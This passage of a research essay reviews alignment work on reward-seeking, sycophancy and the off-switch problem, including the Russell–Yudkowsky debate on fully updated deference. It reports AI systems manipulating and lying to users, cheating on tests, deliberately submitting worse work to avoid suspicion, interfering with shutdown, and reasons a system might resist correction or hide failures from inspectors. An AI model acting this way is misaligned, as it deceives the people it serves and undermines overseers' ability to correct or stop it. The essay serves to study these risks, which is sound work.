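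The most worrying result came when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved well with almost everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

The obvious countermeasures worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's test scores but had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained then stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The study used no real users, and the researchers designed the settings to reward manipulation.

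A milder version of the problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such a trial is a poor way to detect flattery, because users may like a model that has learned to please them.

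*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking, which is how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what will earn a high score. When the grader rewards the right thing, a model that aims for a high score behaves identically to one that aims to do the task, so reward-seeking is hard to observe. Models also recognise when a prompt is testing them. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader rewarded. For one copy, the documents claimed that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, they claimed that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost.

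The experiment used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then got a coding task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
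|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would score well, and far less honest when it predicted that honesty would score poorly. On harmless questions of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and the law changed much less. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, became more than twice as sensitive to the grader after an outside group's training taught it to cheat on software tests.

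These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The documents also described an automated grader rather than a distressed person. But a reward model that predicts people's ratings is also an automated grader, and a model that has learned to satisfy its grader may stop avoiding harm in situations that appear unmonitored.

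Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from newer models. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

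### Judging after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for a rating only after the rater has seen what the AI's advice led to. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues avoid a long wait by showing the rater plausible simulated consequences. Systems trained this way gave better advice about shopping, restaurants and courses than systems trained on immediate ratings. The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that the method helps even if the AI's own model of the world generates the simulated consequences.

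Feedback given in hindsight should catch a fake booking, because the traveller arrives to find no reservation. It probably wouldn't catch a model that talks someone out of a trip, since a person who stays home may never learn that the model failed. A simulation can also leave out a danger the model doesn't foresee, and raters who see a bad result may blame a sound decision for it.

To find out how much harm the method conceals, researchers could plant harms that surface the next day, after a year or never, and keep full records that the raters don't see. If training reduced only the harms that surface quickly, or replaced them with harms that surface later or never, training on hindsight feedback would be teaching the system which harms to hide.

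### Better-informed raters

Developers could also correct for what raters don't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* tested a learner that knew exactly what the raters could see and what they believed about the rest. It chose the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, it still hid errors, because a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so their ratings can't show how they would score each case if they could tell them apart. Real developers would also have to estimate what each rater believes. The paper proves that small mistakes in this estimate do little damage, but only where the ratings would be enough to work out what people want if the estimate were exact.

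Raters could instead question the system about what it did, but that helps only if it answers truthfully. Everitt and colleagues discuss rewarding a system according to its own beliefs about the world rather than its sensor readings. A suitably designed system would then gain nothing from faking a reading, if the reward function interpreted those beliefs correctly. Researchers could test both ideas by planting a fault, telling only the system about it, and checking whether the raters or the reward function detect it.

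### Signals the system doesn't control

An independent water gauge or a surprise inspection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm. In the installation example, with a 50% suspicious rater, a hidden failure appears to be worth −2 and a reported one is worth −4. If inspectors reveal the truth in a fraction $q$ of cases and subtract a further penalty $F$ for concealment, hiding a failure stops paying when

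$$-2(1-q)-(5+F)\,q<-4,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{2}{3+F}$$

With no extra penalty, they would have to inspect more than two-thirds of cases, but a penalty of 97 would reduce that to slightly more than 2%.

The calculation assumes that the system can't tell which cases the inspectors will check. If it can, it will learn to be honest only in those. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors can recognise the harm and that the system can't tamper with their instruments. If several gauges send their readings through one computer, a system that controls the computer can alter all the readings, so the gauges are not independent checks.

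Researchers could test this remedy with Højmark and colleagues' method. After training a system with random inspections, they would teach one copy that inspections continue and another that inspections have ended, then secretly record everything both copies do. If both copies hide equally little, the inspections have probably taught the system to be open. If the second copy starts hiding failures, the inspections have taught the system only to avoid getting caught.

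## Does a system still defer once it has learned from people?

Inspections help only if people can act on what they find, and their last resort is to switch the system off. A value learner that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them, because their use of the switch is evidence. But the reason gets weaker as the system learns. In the original dam example, the system gave a flood a probability of 1% and preferred to announce the release and stop for any alarm. If more evidence lowers that probability to $q$, waiting beats opening the gates at once by

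$$0.95\times800\,q-0.05\times10\,(1-q)=760q-0.5(1-q)$$

The first term is the damage that genuine alarms prevent, and the second is the loss that false alarms cause. The difference is positive only when $q$ is above about one in 1,500. If $q is lower than that, the system is confident enough to prefer opening the gates to promising to stop.

If the system's confidence is justified, nobody loses much. But people most need the off switch when the system has learned the wrong thing, and it may then have no incentive to let them use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference.

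### Three guesses about a river

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains it with a system that considers three possible utility functions. Suppose the system manages a river, and at first thinks people are equally likely to want it for electricity, fishing or farming. It comes to favour electricity and starts generating it, then sees the operators walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that electricity was wrong, which leaves fishing and farming at 50% each.

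The argument assumes that the operators know which use is right and would run the river accordingly, though less skilfully than the system could. With some invented numbers, the system's options look like this:

| Option | If people want fishing | If people want farming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep generating electricity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the river for fishing | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Run the river for farming | 0 | 100 | 50 |
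| Compromise between the two | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down and let people run it | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Shutting down is best. In general, if $u$ is the best compromise and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are what people would bring about if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right, the system prefers to shut down when

$$\tfrac12U_2(u)+\tfrac12U_3(u)<\tfrac12U_2(v_2)+\tfrac12U_3(v_3)$$

This depends on there being no good compromise between the candidates. If the only candidates were paperclips and staples, filling half the universe with each would probably beat anything people would do. A longer and more varied list of candidates makes a good compromise harder to find, which favours deferring to people.

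The system could also avoid the shutdown, watch people until it is clear what they want, and then run the river for that. If it would identify the right use with probability $p$ and get nothing otherwise, this option is worth $100p$, which is more than shutting down is worth whenever $p$ is above 70%.

The system has a reason to resist shutdown even before it finishes learning. It can't yet tell whether people want fishing or farming, but it can foresee that it will find out and then do better than they would. Shutting it down today would prevent that. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent system will be about as willing to accept correction now as it would be after seeing all the evidence.

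### Why hiding the answer doesn't help

If designers made the system believe that it can't learn what people want by watching them, they would also remove its reason to defer. The operators score 70 in the table only because they would act differently depending on whether fishing or farming was right, and an observer can use that difference to tell the two cases apart. If they would do the same thing in both cases, the system could do it too, and no single plan scores more than 55 on average. Shutting down would then be no better than the compromise.

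Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their mistakes, so some uncertainty may be impossible to resolve. According to Arbital, this permanent doubt wouldn't keep the system deferential, because a system that can't learn any more will average over whatever doubt remains and act as though it had one fixed utility function. The system's doubt gives it a reason to listen to people only if they can help to resolve it.

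### When the right answer isn't on the list

So far, the people seem to do better when the system resists, since they get up to 100 instead of 70. They lose control of the river, but the system uses it as they wanted. The argument becomes worrying when the system's list of candidates leaves out what people care about.

Suppose the operators went to the button because the reservoir was about to flood a village upstream, and none of the three utility functions gives any weight to villages. The system will interpret everything the operators do as a clue about fish or crops. It will expect a score of 100, while the people lose the village, for a score of −800. It will also have a reason to stop the operators from adding villages to the list, because by its current standards the longer list would lead to worse decisions.

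Scott Alexander gives a blunter version in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. The people argue that it should let them switch it off, since whatever they made instead would at least be the right colour. The AI asks them what the colour is, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

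### Russell's replies

Alexander sent a draft to both sides and published their comments, including Russell's most direct reply. Russell objects that the paperclip AI must have started by giving zero probability to every goal except making paperclips, which nobody is proposing. He says a system with a broad prior would narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it had more to learn. He thinks the story only repeats the familiar point that a system with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

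Yudkowsky answers that the system doesn't need to be certain to stop investigating. It will stop when more evidence isn't worth gathering, and then act on its average estimate of human values. He expects that estimate to be disastrously far from those values under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. A participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find the problem very compelling.

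Russell also points out that "keep watching" is a plan, which people can approve or reject. If watching is completely harmless, he sees no problem with it. But if the system is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks while it watches, it can't be sure that people will let it continue, so it should ask whether it may keep watching.

This is a strong reply if the system can learn from a refusal. If it has stopped generating and is only watching the river, but the operators still go to press the button, neither fishing nor farming explains why. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related argument that a request to shut down is a credible signal about what will happen if the system continues. It adds that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying such a request and evading it.

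But evidence can only favour a hypothesis that the system has considered. Designers could add a catch-all, "people want something that isn't on this list", and give it a probability of 1%. Suppose people would try to shut down a passive system 95% of the time if the catch-all were true and 1% of the time otherwise. After they try, its probability is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.01}\approx49\%$$

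If resisting loses 800 when the catch-all is true and gains 100 when it isn't, its expected value is about −341, and the system should shut down. A small amount of humility therefore has a large effect. But the designers have to predict how people behave when they want something the designers didn't think of, which is difficult. The original problem also returns if the system expects to work out what is missing by resisting and watching for longer.

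Arbital doubts that any ordinary belief would be enough. A system that sees people approach the shutdown button will update on that, then trust its updated conclusion. People want it to infer that its reasoning will go wrong however much it updates. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be a mistake. The system would need to believe something similar about every option except shutting down. Arbital leaves open whether any decision theory could make this work.

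Russell's last point is that if the system's final utility function gives people 99.9% of what the right one would, they will probably still do far better than they could by themselves. That seems correct, provided the 99.9% describes the outcome the system chooses. Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces might have agreed with people about nearly every scene in its training data, but it would still have given its highest score to a universe of smiling dolls.

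Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning human values is easier to write than the values themselves. Russell compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots, and proving it correct, instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky objects that people would never need to correct a system built on a perfect rule, but that if one line of the rule were faulty, the system wouldn't let them repair it. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, identifies the crux as whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, but he doesn't try to settle it.

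### Why a system might still need people

If a system resists its operators by locking them out of the control room, they may refuse to answer its questions, or lie. In the river example, if this cut the system's chance of identifying the right use from 90% to 60%, shutting down would be the better choice. This reason to defer protects people only from a system that needs their cooperation. A more capable system might learn enough from what people have already written and done.

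People may also know facts that the system doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly could still choose a plan she knows to be disastrous, because the robot lacks key information. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls an agent settled if it sees no value in oversight as a check on either its goal or its competence. A settled agent sees only drawbacks in people's power to override it. An agent that expects people to catch its errors has a reason to keep that power working, even if it has nothing left to learn about their values.

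Clark also warns that a correct goal may not be enough. A settled agent that values human welfare has no reason to kill anyone, but it may still gain by making sure the few people who control the switch never want to use it.

### Where the proofs of deference break

According to the theorem behind the off-switch game, an uncertain robot should always defer to a rational human. Several researchers have studied what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail.

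Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programming error. (CIRL is short for the assistance game's original name.) A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what people want. People know which value is correct. But one system in ten has a sign error and scores the −50 as +54. That system will take the risky action whatever people say or do, because the error is in how it scores outcomes, and it treats its scoring method as certain.

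A faulty system meets the −50 case 5% of the time, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The other 95% of cases can add at most 2 points each, which raises the average by at most 1.9, so people would do better never to switch the system on. Adding a shutdown command doesn't change this if the system is free to ignore it.

A command that the system can't ignore works much better. People ask for the safe action, then shut the system down if it starts on the risky one. This earns 1 point from a working system and 0 from a faulty one:

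$$0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$$

However, if the faulty system can find a route to the risky action that avoids the button, the losses return. Carey tries two ways to remove the incentive to avoid the button. A large reward for shutting down makes the working system shut down as well, so it never does anything useful. A reward equal to what the system would have earned by continuing is fragile, because even a small net benefit from avoiding the button, such as being able to use its parts elsewhere, would lead the system to avoid it. Carey instead suggests a small shutdown module with code simple enough for engineers to verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

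Neth goes back to the more confident Rob, who expected Alice's hotel to be worth between −10 and 90, and lets him misread her. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, asking and obeying is worth

$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times45+0.1\,\epsilon\times(-5)=40.5-41\epsilon$$

Booking at once is still worth 40, so Rob should book without asking if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. The limit was about 18% when Alice's mistakes followed the Boltzmann formula, because then she hardly ever refused a stay she would have loved. Here she is as likely to give the wrong answer about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one.

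Neth's example also shows that a system may value and learn from everything people say without deferring to them. At $\epsilon=2\%$, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice's answer if he could ignore it. If she refuses, there is an 84% chance that she really doesn't want the hotel, but booking it is still worth about +2.8 on average, because she would lose little if she disliked it and might gain a lot if she liked it. Whether it is sensible for Rob to ignore her refusal depends on his prior, but the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to get things like the prior exactly right.

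Neth adds that some agents would turn down free information. An agent may prefer not to receive evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case, can't assign exact probabilities, or isn't sure it will update correctly. Doubt about updating is hard to avoid, because exact Bayesian updating is intractable and any real system can malfunction.

### A rational person who doesn't know everything

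A robot can have a good reason to bypass a person even if she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

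| Her operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0 she expects an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects +2, so she agrees. The overall average is

$$\frac{0+0-1+5}{4}=1$$

It is better for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average becomes

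$$\frac{3-1+5+0}{4}=1.75$$

Giving the user more information, or letting the assistant tell her more, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when she can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks her. When she can see the full number, it asks about only one of the two types of code. A request then reveals which type the code is, and she knows enough to use that information. If the assistant asked about both types, she would lose it. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the assistant send one more message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. But if it can tell her everything it has seen, it loses nothing by always deferring.

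They prove that when one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make every decision without loss. This supports part of Arbital's argument, because a system that has learned everything people know loses nothing by never deferring to them again. This does no harm in the game, because the system is maximising the right utility function. The proof also assumes a single decision and free human feedback.

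### Learning from recipes

In these games the robot starts with its beliefs, but in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) it learns them first. A person sends the robot a list of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates her utility function from the list, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one, or propose the new one and let her decide.

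As in the original off-switch game, a robot with no uncertainty left won't defer to someone who makes mistakes. If sending a message also reduces utility, the robot won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices in each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and the two that used cruder approximations made decisions similar to those of the most accurate one. With more choices to learn from, these three would become less uncertain and move towards never deferring, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

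Benavoli and colleagues then allow for incomplete preferences, for instance when one recipe is tastier and the other is healthier. The robot can rank one action above another only if that action is no worse by any standard. If the person is rational and the robot is uncertain, no other action beats deferring, but if the person makes errors and the robot has no uncertainty, some other action always does. In many of the remaining cases the robot can't rank deferring against acting, so its designers would have to choose a default. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more when it has several utility functions to estimate, because it will be less certain of each one, but they haven't proved this.

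### Obeying a stop regardless

The main alternative is to make the system stop when someone tells it to, whatever it has inferred about what they want. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give three conditions for this to be safe. The system must be obedient, meaning that it always shuts down on request. The person must be vigilant, meaning that she requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, continuing would be worse than stopping. The system must also be cautious, meaning that it keeps things in a state where shutting it down does no harm on average.

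Together these guarantee that the system doesn't leave people worse off on average. If $U_{\text{stop}}$ is the utility people would get if the system shut down,

$$\mathbb{E}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{stop}}]\ge0$$

The first step holds because she stops the system whenever stopping is better, and the second is the definition of caution. Neither step uses the system's estimate of how good its plan is, so a sign error like the one in Carey's earlier example can't invalidate the proof as long as all three conditions still hold.

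Caution matters because a system could obey every command and still make itself indispensable. Suppose it has taken over a town's pumps. Running it does 100 points of harm, but stopping it would do 1,000, so a vigilant operator would leave it on.

Vigilance also requires somebody to supervise the system constantly, and the system mustn't hide what they need to know. Even then, the guarantee allows some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might reasonably let it continue because the total effect is good. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers would need workable approximations of vigilance and caution. Both depend on what is good for people, so the problem of learning values remains.

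A system that shut down whenever it should, without being asked, would not need constant supervision, but people might not meaningfully control it. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. It still shuts down at the right times because it has worked out what the user really wants. People would then be relying on the system's inferences again, which obedience was supposed to avoid.

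It is also unclear how to make a capable system obedient. Some early designs made up for the reward a system would lose by shutting down, so that it had no reason to protect itself. But such a system also has no reason to keep its shutdown button working or to make sure that people have the information they need. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that a system that accepts corrections while it learns may gain by manipulating people into making dangerous corrections that remove whatever limits its score.

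More recent proposals try to separate obedience from knowledge of human values. Nayebi's weighted scores, for example, put obedience above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts updates to it, and points out that the off-switch result only helps with a system that is already trying to maximise human utility. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system learns from its rewards when to act alone and when to ask. Its deference therefore depends on those rewards rather than on uncertainty about values, and the rewards could lead it to ask too rarely.

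An obedient system will also obey people who are mistaken. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car would stop in traffic if its toddler passenger pressed the off switch. Designers can limit who has access to the switch, but then they have to decide in advance whose judgement to trust.

### What each side would have to show

For Russell to be right, designers would need a learning rule whose final result is good for people even when a powerful system pursues it to the limit. The rule would have to work despite programming errors and the approximations that real computers need. In practice, a weaker result might be enough, namely that people will keep knowing things the system needs for as long as its model of them is unreliable.

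Yudkowsky's claim is harder to prove because it covers every learning rule anyone can currently state, so one good rule would refute it. To make the claim convincing, its supporters would have to show that realistic rules go badly wrong in ways that a catch-all hypothesis doesn't fix, and that a system could learn all it needs without people's cooperation. Supporters of obedience would have to show that a system will still stop when it is confident that stopping is a mistake and could easily bypass the button.

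*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. These results are evidence that models don't automatically obey. But researchers hadn't built those models to track their uncertainty about human values, so the experiments can't show whether a system defers less as it learns about those values.

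A version of Laidlaw and colleagues' building game could test that more directly if it included a button that ends the session and an easy way for the assistant to disable it. In half the games, the player would want a house unlike anything on the assistant's list of possible goals. The player would press the button early in some games and, in others, only after the assistant had seen hundreds of moves.

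If late presses led the assistant to disable the button mainly when the player's house was missing from its list, that would be a concrete example of Yudkowsky's worry. If the assistant instead noticed that nothing on its list explained the player's moves, and let the session end, Russell's approach would have passed a test it could have failed. The researchers should also include an assistant trained to obey the button, and have some players press it by mistake when their house is nearly finished. An assistant that stops even for those players is obeying the command rather than acting on its own estimate of what they want.
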